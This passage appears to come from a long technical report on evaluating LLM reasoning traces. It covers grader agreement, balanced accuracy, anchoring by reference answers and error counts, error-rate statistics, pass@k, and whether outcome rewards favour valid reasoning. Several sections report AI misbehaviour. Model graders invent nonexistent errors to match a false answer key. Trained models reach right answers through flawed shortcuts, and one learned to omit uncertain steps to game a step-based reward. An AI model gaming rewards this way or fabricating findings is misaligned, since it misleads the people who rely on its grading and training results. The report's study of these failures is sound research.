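| Which step is the first error? | 51.4% | 43.4% |

In the main study, the last figure covers only traces in which both sides named a step. Choosing steps at random would have produced 15.1% agreement, so the labels are informative, but the two sides still disagreed about the location nearly half the time. The 79.3% is also less impressive than it looks, because if each side found errors in about 45% of traces, the rate in the final labels, they would agree about half the time by chance.

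Graders disagree partly because some errors span two steps. If one line sets up an equation ambiguously and the next misreads it, a grader could reasonably mark either line. In the pilot, agreement rose to 64.3% when marks one step apart counted as a match. The largest source of dispute was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and abandons it. The researchers decided that trying an approach is not an error, but a false claim made while trying it is.

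Other studies report higher agreement partly because their graders saw each other's work. In *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labelled each of 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. When they disagreed, they read each other's labels and reasons and could change their own labels, in up to two rounds. The researchers discarded about 15% of the solutions, and all three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the rest. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), GPT-5.6 proposed which step was the first wrong one, and a human inspector read that step and then looked for earlier errors. Both methods can produce good labels, but neither shows how often independent readers would pick the same step.

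*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) is a better model for reporting. Two annotators judged each response as they received information in stages, and the researchers measured agreement before another annotator settled the disputes. Agreement on the yes-or-no labels was between 95.0% and 99.9%, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was as low as 0.726. When nearly every step is sound, two annotators can agree almost all the time by rarely flagging anything.

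### Balanced accuracy

Scoring model graders has a similar problem. On the 237 physics traces, a grader that passed every trace would be right about the 130 sound ones (55%) but would find no errors. A grader that flagged every trace would catch all the errors but would not help decide which traces to reject.

*Balanced accuracy* gives flawed and sound traces equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{flawed traces flagged}}{\text{all flawed traces}} + \frac{\text{sound traces passed}}{\text{all sound traces}}\right)$$

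The first fraction is called recall or sensitivity, and the second is called specificity. A grader that passes everything scores ½(0 + 1) = 0.5, one that flags everything scores ½(1 + 0) = 0.5, and a perfect grader scores 1.

Now consider a grader that never reads a step. It compares the final answer with the reference answer and flags the trace if they differ. It flags all 83 traces with a wrong answer and none of the 24 with a correct answer and a false step, so it catches 83 of the 107 flawed traces. It also passes all 130 sound ones. Its score is

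$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{83}{107} + \frac{130}{130}\right) = \frac{1}{2}(0.776 + 1) = 0.888.$$

Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models as graders. The table shows how well the models graded without a reference answer, and includes the answer-comparing grader for contrast.

| Grader | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.2% | 7.8% | 0.525 |
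| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 38.0% | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34.3% | 73.6% | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.8% | 54.3% | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.6% | 83.7% | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.9% | 89.9% | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 82.2% | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 96.1% | 0.844 |
| Comparing answers only | 77.6% | 100% | 0.888 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash would rank first by recall, though it flagged nearly every trace. The answer-comparing grader beats all eight models even though it can't detect a bad derivation behind a right answer or locate any error. Its score is high because wrong answers outnumbered these hidden errors. With equal numbers of each, it would have caught only half of the flawed traces and scored 0.75.

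### What a reference answer adds

The eight models graded every trace under four conditions. In the first three, they saw no reference answer, one described as unverified, or one certified as correct. In the fourth, each model gave its verdict without a reference answer, then saw the certified answer and could revise its verdict. The prompts with a reference answer included a warning that a solution can reach a correct answer through a false step.

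| Reference answer | Balanced accuracy | First false step located |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| Unverified | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| Certified | 0.796 | 37.9% |
| Certified, after a first verdict | 0.783 | 41.8% |

The last column is the share of the 107 flawed traces in which the grader flagged the trace and named the labelled step. Even with a certified answer, the models named the labelled step in well under half of the flawed traces, and their average balanced accuracy was lower than that of the grader that only compares answers.

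The gain in detection came from traces with wrong answers. On those 83 traces, certification raised average recall by 0.299. On the 24 traces with a correct answer and a false step, recall fell by 0.083, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.196 to +0.030, so the result doesn't establish either a gain or a loss.

When given the certified answer, Qwen3-32B flagged 96% of the wrong-answer traces and Claude Fable 5 flagged 99%. Without it, Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance overall, while Fable 5 was the best of the eight. A weak model can almost match a strong one on these traces because a grader can tell there is an error somewhere just by comparing the trace's answer with the certified one.

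The models' revisions followed the same pattern. Among traces they had first passed, seeing the certified answer led them to flag 93.8% of those with a wrong answer, but only 18.0% of those with a correct answer and a false step. Revealing the answer also led them to withdraw more flags than simply asking them to reconsider did. The withdrawal rate was 41 percentage points higher on sound traces, where withdrawing was correct, and 19 points higher on the 24 flawed traces, where it was a mistake.

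#### Flags that come too late

With a certified answer, graders also placed their flags later in the trace. The share of flawed traces they missed fell from 38% to 17%, but the share they flagged at a step after the first false one rose from 21% to 35%. The graders may have worked backwards from the wrong answer until they found something to object to, although the experiment can't confirm this.

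*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that when a grader checks each step against the accepted steps before it, the first step it rejects may only expose an earlier error. If a model misreads a height of R as 2R and uses 2R consistently, the first visible contradiction might appear only several lines later. To find which number caused an error, a tester should therefore follow the quantities in the flagged line back to the problem.

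### Certifying the wrong answer

Traces with wrong answers and traces with hidden errors might differ in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. To rule out these differences, Yeadon and colleagues kept each trace fixed and changed only the answer labeled correct in the prompt. They used seven of the graders, leaving out Kimi K3 because its randomness setting couldn't be lowered.

The first experiment, applied to Anna's pens, would show a grader "after the loss 9 remain" twice, once with 10 labeled as the correct answer and once with 9. The researchers did this with 82 flawed physics traces. When graders saw the trace's own wrong answer labeled as correct, the share of traces they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they saw the right answer, and 39 points lower than when they saw no reference answer.

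Strong graders were no less affected by seeing an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% of traces when it saw no answer and 27% when it saw one. For Claude Fable 5, the share fell from 83% to 19%.

The false certificate often led graders to pass a trace even when they had already located its error exactly. Of 177 such grader-trace pairs, graders passed 98 when the trace's own wrong answer was certified, compared with only 2 when the true answer was certified.

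In the second experiment, the researchers took 50 sound traces and gave graders a wrong answer from another model as the certified key to each question. The share of traces that graders flagged rose by 58 percentage points. Of the 199 new flags, 165 blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the conclusion. In those cases, the graders reported nonexistent errors in sound steps instead of just noting, accurately, that the final answer disagreed with the key.

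It is reasonable for a grader to defer to a certified answer if the certificate is reliable, because a matching answer makes an error less likely and a different answer proves that there is one. But the resulting score then measures two skills at once, since a grader can score highly either by following the physics argument or by comparing two numbers.

False certificates also occur by accident. Of the 99 questions the researchers examined closely, 16 had an incorrect or physically defective reference answer. The researchers corrected the key for the 14 that stayed in the study. If someone uses such a benchmark as published and their model reproduces a wrong key, they have unknowingly recreated the conditions of the first experiment.

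#### Full solutions

A reference solution can mislead graders in the same way. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 1,151 AI-written answers to school and university questions. The average of the five models' marks differed from the human mark by 12.7% of the available marks when the models had no solution, 8.3% when they had a correct one, and 31.6% when they had a deliberately false one, such as a solution with the main number doubled or the sign flipped. The prompt told the models to mark strictly by comparison with the solution, so some of the difference with false solutions came from following that instruction.

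A correct solution can still help a grader because it provides steps to compare, which a bare answer doesn't. This is especially useful for proofs, which may have no short answer. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) finds that model graders judge progress poorly without reference solutions or marking schemes. Of the 20 proofs on which the grades differed most, 80% were polished texts with fundamental logical errors.

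The practical compromise is to record the grader's verdict before showing any reference material, then let the grader revise it. In the physics study, this approach located more errors than any other condition. It also lets the tester see what changed between the two verdicts.

Researchers still often skip the first verdict. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the reference derivation and the final answer before asking it to locate the first error in each trace. The model found 231 traces that reached a correct answer despite an error. The physics results suggest that it could have missed others, though the reference derivation may have helped it catch errors.

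### Numbers that anchor the grader

A number in the grader's prompt can distort the grading even if it isn't an answer to the problem. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages by learners of English and asked them to list the grammatical errors. Some prompts stated an error count, which was either correct, two too high or two too low.

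When the stated number rose by four, the four GPT and Claude models reported 3.28 to 3.74 more errors, an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94, compared with 0.05 for Jev and the dice. The two Gemini models' counts changed by only 0.14 and 0.21, but these models reported too few errors in every condition, so a general tendency to underreport may explain the small change.

When given no number, GPT-4o reported one of the four errors in a passage. When told there were six, it reported the same error and added five unfounded complaints, including four about spaces that didn't exist. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 errors in a passage with four, but only two when told to expect two.

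"Anchoring" may be the wrong name for this, because the prompt asserted the number as a fact about the passage, and a model could report it simply by following instructions. Either way, a correct count is no longer evidence that the model found the errors. On a subset of 83 passages, stating the true number raised a score based only on counts by 0.22 on average, while a score for the corrections themselves rose by 0.04. The models mostly got better at reporting the right number of errors, and hardly better at locating them.

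Nobody has shown that the effect is equally large for reasoning traces. But a prompt such as "find the three mistakes in this solution" also states how many mistakes there are, and a grader that follows it will produce three whether or not they exist. In Yang's experiment, saying only that a passage contained errors had a much smaller effect. Two models showed a clear increase of about half an error, and the other four showed no reliable change.

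Sample marks can also make a grader look better than it is. In their study of marking, Yeadon and colleagues had the five models mark short physics essays out of 100. The models gave an average of 52.4, while people gave 66.3. After seeing example essays with their human marks, the models gave an average of 64.0, but they still put the essays in an order almost unrelated to the human one. They had learned what marks to give without learning which essays deserved them. (The human markers hardly agreed on the order either, so it was a poor standard for this test.)

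### The 24 hidden errors

Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 traces with a correct answer and a false step by the role the error played.

| Role of the error | Traces | Example | Flagged, no answer | Flagged, certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an abandoned attempt, or repaired later | 8 | The trace says that a matrix has rank 1, then calculates the correct rank d | 45% | 36% |
| In a claim the answer doesn't need | 7 | The trace misdescribes a wave's phase when the question asks for its amplitude | 45% | 38% |
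| In a calculation whose result survives | 7 | A wrong factor of 1 or −1 appears twice and cancels | 57% | 55% |
| In the main argument | 2 | The answer is right by luck | 88% | 56% |

In the first two rows, the answer doesn't depend on the false step, so those derivations are still valid. Only the nine traces in the last two rows are false positives. Readers can ignore a corrected error if they only want to know whether to believe the answer, but it matters if they want to reuse an intermediate result.

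Both lucky answers depended on a coincidence. One question asked which group of parameters in a physical model of a violin would change when a mute was clamped onto the bridge, and whether the last parameter in that group would go up or down. That parameter was a resonance frequency, but the reasoning in the trace for "down" was that an amplitude would decrease. The mute's added mass also lowers the frequency, so "down" was correct.

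The other question was how many eigenvalues of an equation lie below 14. The correct count is three: zero, about 11.79 and about 11.85. The trace wrongly treated every non-zero eigenvalue as occurring exactly twice, and also used a wrong frequency. It counted zero and one such pair, which also makes three. Changing the threshold to 11.82 would expose the pairing mistake, because two eigenvalues lie below 11.82, and a method that counts zero once and the others in identical pairs can only give an odd number.

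#### How much weight they can bear

Twenty-four traces are enough to show that leading models make hidden errors, and that a certified answer did not help these graders find those errors as much as it helped them find errors in wrong-answer traces. The gain in recall on wrong-answer traces exceeded the change on the 24 traces by 0.382 (confidence interval 0.256 to 0.506), and it was the larger of the two for all eight graders.

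These results are not enough to show that certification makes graders worse at finding hidden errors. A fall of 0.083 amounts to two traces out of 24 for the average grader. The labels are also less certain than the others, since the lead author had to decide 16 of the 24. The percentages for the two lucky answers are based on so few verdicts that the fall from 88% to 56% means little.

The people and models who labelled the traces had access to the reference answer, so they may have missed subtle errors in correct-answer traces for the same reason the graders did. The annotation rules also didn't count an unsupported but plausible claim as false, so a trace that guessed the right result and asserted it could be among the 130 labelled "sound". The study is therefore better evidence about how well graders find false statements than about how well they find guesses.

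The experiments with swapped certificates don't depend on the 24, so they are stronger evidence that agreement with the stated answer affects how a grader judges the steps.

### Graders on other subjects

Mathematics benchmarks that ask for the first error also show a gap between detecting an error and locating it. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by leading models to recent olympiad problems, and experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an insufficiently justified claim, which is a stricter rule than the physics study used. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.897 for deciding whether a solution contained an error, but 0.706 for identifying the first one.

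Balanced accuracy can still overrate a grader that passes nearly every solution on the harder task of naming the first error. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.494 on this task. Its *balanced F1*, which replaces the ordinary average of the two shares with their harmonic mean, was 0.025, because the harmonic mean is close to zero whenever either share is. Together the two scores imply that the model passed about 98% of the sound solutions and located the first error in about 1% of the flawed ones.

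LSR-Ben uses the same harmonic mean for its science and logic problems, here called F1 and given out of 100. Sun and colleagues compared general language models with process reward models, which developers train specifically to score each step. They also ran the models on ProcessBench, an older mathematics benchmark. The last two columns cover the flawed solutions in LSR-Ben.

| Model | F1, mathematics | F1, science and logic | Flagged too early | Flagged too late or missed |
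|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 63.8 | 24% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.8 | 55.4 | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 50.1 | 42% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 | 17% | 57% |

The first three are general models, and the last is the best of the 13 process reward models. It nearly matched DeepSeek V3.2 on mathematics, which it was trained on, but scored far below it on the other subjects. It mostly missed errors, while GPT-5.5 more often marked a sound step as wrong before reaching the real error. These scores are without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.5's score rose to 58.9, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose only to 64.4.

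The balance between missed errors and false alarms varies just as much for full proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 95 valid proofs and passed 112 flawed ones. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected 17 valid proofs but passed 251 flawed ones. The smaller model would waste less of an author's time on false alarms, but it would be a poor choice for deciding which proofs to publish without anyone reading them.

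Graders can also reject a valid solution because it uses an unusual method. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested this with linear equations, where a program can generate both standard and unusual solutions and label every step exactly. Models that graded the standard solutions well often failed on valid unusual ones, especially when they had to identify the first invalid step. Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts sometimes made this worse, because a grader with a systematic error repeats it each time. A second check is more useful if a different model or a person does it.

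## Counting the errors and comparing models

After graders label a set of traces, calculating the error rate takes one division. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an error, how the testers chose the questions, and how easy the answers are to guess.

### What counts as an error

In the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues found a false step in 24 of the 154 traces with a correct answer. The share of correct answers with a "bad derivation" ranges from 1.3% to 15.6%, depending on which of those steps count.

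| What counts | Traces | Share of the 154 |
|---|---|---|
| Any false step | 24 | 15.6% |
| The same, without abandoned attempts and repaired errors | 16 | 10.4% |
| A false step in the working that leads to the answer | 9 | 5.8% |
| No valid argument for the answer | 2 | 1.3% |

The first row suits someone who wants to reuse intermediate results, and the third row includes only false positives. No row includes plausible claims that the trace never justified.

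The rate also depends on the denominator. Yeadon and colleagues report the last row as 2 of all 237 traces, or 0.8%, which is how often a reader would encounter such a trace. Among correct answers alone, the rate is 1.3%. A model can lower the first rate simply by getting fewer answers right.

Other researchers count errors differently. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics problems, accepts a complete answer with an error that the model explicitly corrects, but not one with an unresolved contradiction in a required argument. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts any correct answer with a logically invalid step as flawed, so its error rates will be higher than PHYRD's for the same traces.

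#### Correcting for the grader

Even with an agreed definition, a grader's false alarms can swamp a low error rate. If $r$ is the true share of false positives among correct answers, $s$ the share of them that the grader catches, and $a$ the share of sound solutions that it wrongly flags, the grader will flag a share

$$f = rs + (1-r)a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{f-a}{s-a}.$$

In Mang and colleagues' comparison with human graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 97.0% of the false positives and wrongly flagged 16.8% of the sound solutions. If it flagged 20% of another model's correct answers with the same error rates, the true share of false positives would be only (0.200 − 0.168)/(0.970 − 0.168), or about 4%. Most of the flags would be false alarms, so a tester needs some human labels before reporting a model grader's count as an error rate.

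### Questions that another model failed

Mang and colleagues tested four leading models on 32 questions for which a small model had reached the right answer only by faulty working. The models had false-positive rates of 14% to 48%. Selecting questions this way favours those with a tempting wrong route, so the rates are not representative of questions in general.

For example, suppose 2% of a strong model's correct answers are false positives on 900 ordinary questions, and 20% are on 100 tempting ones. If it answers all 1,000 correctly, its natural rate is 3.8%, but a test of only tempting questions would give 20%.

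The selection also favours questions that the small model rarely solved. If each of its correct answers independently has a 38% chance of being a false positive, a question with one correct answer in 32 attempts has a 38% chance of qualifying. With two correct answers the chance is 14%, and with ten it is less than 0.01%. This set is useful for finding errors to study, but a tester who wants to know how often they occur naturally has to draw questions at random from the kind of work that interests them.

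Comparing models on their correct answers can mislead even when the questions are a fair sample. In this invented example, Model B is better on both kinds of question:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: flawed / correct | 4 / 80 (5%) | 3 / 5 (60%) | 7 / 85 (8%) |
| Model B: flawed / correct | 2 / 80 (2.5%) | 16 / 40 (40%) | 18 / 120 (15%) |

Model B's overall rate is nearly twice as high because it solves far more of the hard questions, where both models' derivations are often wrong. Reporting the rates by difficulty, or only for questions that both models solved, avoids this problem.

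### Intervals for small counts

GPT-5's rate in that test was 4 of 29, or 13.8%. To show how much a count this small could vary by chance, a tester can calculate a 95% confidence interval, using a method that would capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson interval works well for small counts. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ cases, with $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

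For 4 of 29, the Wilson formula gives (0.204 ± 0.142)/1.132, or about 6% to 31%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 1% to 26%. It fails when the count is zero, because its interval then has no width. The Wilson interval for 0 of 20 runs from 0% to 16%, so 20 solutions without an error don't rule out an error rate of one in seven.

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is clear. The interval for o4-mini's 12 of 25 is 30% to 67%, which just overlaps GPT-5's, but a standard test of two proportions gives p ≈ 0.006 for the difference. The same test gives p ≈ 0.15 for GPT-5 against Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8 of 27, so those two rates could easily be equal.

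Small differences can be mistaken for real effects if nobody calculates the standard error. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 problems with the start of a faulty solution already written. An untrained model solved 20, and a model trained with an ordinary outcome reward solved 19. The researchers conclude that such training makes models more susceptible to misleading working. By their own formula, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so a difference of one problem is no evidence of that. Their main result, 24 solved after training on flawed working, exceeds 19 by less than one standard error of the difference.

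All of these formulas assume independent cases. Each physics question had three traces, one from each model, and a misleading question could cause errors in all three. Yeadon and colleagues therefore resampled questions instead of traces. They drew 79 questions at random with replacement, kept all the traces for each question drawn, recalculated the result, and repeated this 2,000 times. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

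### Correct answers by guessing

A blind guess is right 25% of the time on a multiple-choice question with four options, and 0.1% of the time when the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If a model knows the answer to a share $s$ of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance $g$ of being right, its accuracy $c$ is

$$c = s + (1-s)g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{c-g}{1-g}.$$

If a model solves 60% of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected accuracy is 70%. Lucky guesses account for 10 of those 70 points, or one in seven correct answers.

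Figures from Ding and colleagues show how much the answer format can matter. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with an outcome reward, then used Qwen3-32B to look for flawed reasoning behind the trained model's correct answers. They also checked 20 correct answers from each benchmark by hand.

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Whole number, 0–999 | Four options |
| Accuracy | 38.9% | 51.0% |
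| Share of correct answers from blind guessing, by the formula | 0.2% | 32% |
| Flawed, according to Qwen3-32B | 15.5% | 45.7% |
| Flawed, according to the human check | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Blind guessing could account for much of the flawed reasoning on GPQA but almost none of it on AIME. The two benchmarks also cover different subjects, so the answer format may not explain the whole gap between them.

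Models rarely guess blindly, though. A model that can eliminate two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and one that tries simple fractions of a number in the question can do much better than one in a thousand. Open expressions have no fixed list of options, so no formula gives $g$. An answer such as $2^{1009}$ is hard to guess, but "n = 1" and "all even numbers" are obvious guesses.

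In those cases the tester can estimate $g$ by making the model answer without written working. This tends to overestimate $g$, since the model may calculate or remember some answers without writing anything down. The correction applies only to averages, so someone still has to examine the traces to find out which answers were guesses.

### Several attempts at each question

Researchers often let a model attempt a question many times and report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled solutions are correct, the estimate is

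$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ solutions drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. The verified version replaces $c$ with $d$, the number of solutions with both a correct answer and a valid derivation.

Suppose a model writes 32 solutions, of which 8 have the correct answer and 2 of those 8 are valid. For four attempts,

$$\text{pass@}4 = 1 - \frac{10{,}626}{35{,}960} = 0.70, \qquad \text{verified pass@}4 = 1 - \frac{27{,}405}{35{,}960} = 0.24.$$

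| Attempts | pass@k | Verified pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.999 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 1 | 1 |

Both measures reach 1 with enough attempts, even though three quarters of the correct answers are false positives at every $k$. Pass@k for large $k$ measures what a model can solve given many attempts. A user who receives one response needs the first row and the share of correct answers with valid derivations, 2 of 8.

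A large $k$ also makes a lucky correct answer more likely. A program that guesses a random whole number from 0 to 999 would solve an AIME problem at least once in 1,024 attempts with probability $1 - 0.999^{1024}$, or about 64%. The outcome-trained model of Mang and colleagues scored 57.9% on the same measure, pass@1024. A model tends to repeat the same few wrong answers, so this one wasn't guessing at random, but a score of this size is not by itself evidence of mathematical ability.

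Verification reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because more attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 30 of 1,024 attempts without ever deriving it. A grader that misses 3% of false positives, as Gemini did, would have about a 60% chance of accepting at least one of the 30 if its mistakes are independent.

### Do outcome rewards favour valid reasoning?

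These measures are central to a dispute about outcome rewards, also known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Models trained this way usually have a higher pass@1 than their base models. But in 2025, Yue and colleagues found that as the number of attempts increased, the base models caught up and then solved more problems than the trained models. They suggested that RLVR adds no new reasoning and only makes the model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find, while reducing their variety.

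*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a mechanism for the loss. On a problem that a model rarely solves, training may settle on a common wrong approach before the model samples a correct one.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k counts right answers that the base model reached by bad reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with outcome rewards, using CoT-Pass@K, which also checks the reasoning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every $k$ up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the base model's training ended before that competition.

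The advantage was much less visible on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems with free-form answers. Wen and colleagues attribute this to training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

The judge is the weak point of the study. An 8-billion-parameter model checked each derivation several times, and Wen and colleagues reported the results separately for derivations accepted by at least one check, by most checks, and by all of them. They also read some of the hardest cases themselves. Repeated checks help with random mistakes but don't correct a consistent bias. The judge had to reject incomplete reasoning as well as wrong reasoning, so a base model that writes tersely might lose credit for sound solutions. Wrongly accepted solutions would instead help the base model catch up at large $k$.

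#### Why both sides can be right

Wen and colleagues also prove that outcome rewards favour valid reasoning under certain conditions. Their proof applies to GRPO, a common training method in which a model writes a group of attempts at one problem. Each attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

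Let $p$ be the share of attempts with a valid derivation, $\alpha$ the chance that a valid derivation ends in the correct answer, $\beta$ the same chance for an invalid one, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. For a large group, the average advantages are

$$A_{\text{valid}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{invalid}} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

If valid derivations reach the right answer more often than invalid ones, the first is positive and the second is negative, so valid derivations should become more common.

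But these are averages, and an average can hide a successful shortcut. Suppose that 40 of 100 attempts are valid and that 20 of the 60 invalid ones use the same shortcut:

| Attempts | Number | Correct answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 40 | 36 | +0.84 |
| Invalid, using the shortcut | 20 | 12 | +0.24 |
| Invalid, other | 40 | 0 | −0.96 |

The invalid attempts have an average advantage of −0.56, as the theorem predicts. The shortcut still becomes more common, because it is right 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the group as a whole. Training makes it less common only once the group's accuracy passes 60%. A shortcut that is always right, such as recalling a memorized answer, would never have a negative advantage.

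Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their condition can fail, in which case training may reinforce a bias that happens to give right answers. Their theorem also covers only the training problems and assumes a large group of attempts, whereas the mechanism in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* depends on a small one.

#### What happens during training

Wen and colleagues repeated the training of DAPO-Qwen-32B and found that the share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose steadily during training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

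Ding and colleagues saw no such rise. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its accuracy improved, but about 30% of its correct answers had flawed reasoning throughout training. The two studies used different models and judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes outcome rewards, but its figures partly support them. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before this training, and in 8% after training with outcome rewards alone. The two figures may come from different questions, so they don't show that the rate fell by that much, but they don't fit the idea that this training generally makes reasoning worse.

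The strongest evidence against relying on outcome rewards comes from outside competition mathematics. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties of its traces before and after:

- *Causal importance:* They cut the trace at successive points, made the model answer at once, and measured how far the probability of its final answer differed from the probability after the full trace.
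- *Sufficiency:* They deleted the answer from the trace and asked GPT-4o mini to work it out, with and without seeing the question. The trace passed if both answers agreed.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On some matrix manipulation tasks, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to vague plans. Only tasks on which accuracy rose by more than 50 points reliably improved on both measures. For tasks whose traces ended up low on both, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well.

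Both properties differ from validity, since a model can write a valid derivation that it didn't need, and a wrong derivation can lead GPT-4o mini to the same answer twice. The results do show that accuracy can rise without the trace contributing to the answer. Yu and colleagues improved both properties, with no loss of accuracy, by adding them to the reward.

Outcome rewards seem to favour valid reasoning when it is the model's most reliable way to get the right answer. They don't discourage a shortcut that works equally well, and a rise in accuracy doesn't show which of the two the model has learned.

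### Penalizing flawed solutions

Rubric rewards are one way to make the reward depend on the steps. Ding and colleagues use a simpler scheme that gives a wrong answer −1, a correct answer with flawed reasoning 0, and a correct answer with sound reasoning 1.

Because GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average, the 0 reward encourages flawed but correct solutions early in training and penalizes them later, once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. If 10% of attempts are sound, 20% are flawed but correct, and 70% are wrong, the average reward is −0.6. A flawed but correct solution is above average, so training makes it more probable. When 60% are sound and 20% are wrong, the average is +0.4, so the same solution is below average and training makes it less probable.

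To find the flawed solutions, Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter detector on labels from Qwen3-32B. With the new reward, Qwen2.5-32B did better than with an outcome reward alone:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 38.9% → 42.4% | 29.5% → 33.5% | 51.0% → 53.1% |
| Flawed, according to Qwen3-32B | 15.5% → 7.1% | 10.9% → 1.7% | 45.7% → 42.0% |
| Flawed, according to the human check | 4 → 2 of 20 | 1 → 0 of 20 | 10 → 7 of 20 |

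Qwen3-32B both supplied the detector's training labels and judged the result, so the trained model may partly have learned to avoid what Qwen3-32B flags. The human check did not rely on Qwen3-32B, but it was small. Its error count across the three benchmarks fell from 15 of 60 to 9 of 60, which could be chance (p ≈ 0.17).

Rewarding individual steps can also backfire. Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error to discourage jumps in the reasoning, but the model learned to leave out the steps it was not confident about, which produced more jumps.

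Ye and colleagues had a similar problem when they added a step score to the outcome reward. Their model wrote long, repetitive solutions, which raised its average score, but its accuracy across five benchmarks was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for the outcome reward alone. They had more success with PROF, a method that uses the step scores only to choose which solutions to train on. It generates more solutions than it needs, keeps the correct ones with the best step scores, and balances them with wrong ones. The reward depends only on the answer. Two versions of PROF reached 50.6% and 51.7%.

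The filter is only somewhat better than chance at removing flawed solutions. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would have removed 50%. The filter would therefore reduce the flawed share from 26% to about 18%. Claude found flaws in 6% of the correct answers from the model trained with PROF and 8% of those from the model trained without it. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take roughly 2,500 correct answers from each model.

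### Grading whole proofs

A more direct way to deny credit for guesses is to set problems that ask for a proof and to mark the argument. One problem from the 2025 USAMO, the final round of the main American school mathematics competition, concerns the fraction

$$\frac{\binom{n}{0}^k + \binom{n}{1}^k + \dots + \binom{n}{n}^k}{n+1},$$

where $k$ and $n$ are positive integers. The task is to find every $k$ for which the fraction is a whole number whatever the value of $n$. The answer, all even $k$, is easy to guess after trying a few cases. On a benchmark that checks only answers, that guess would earn full marks.

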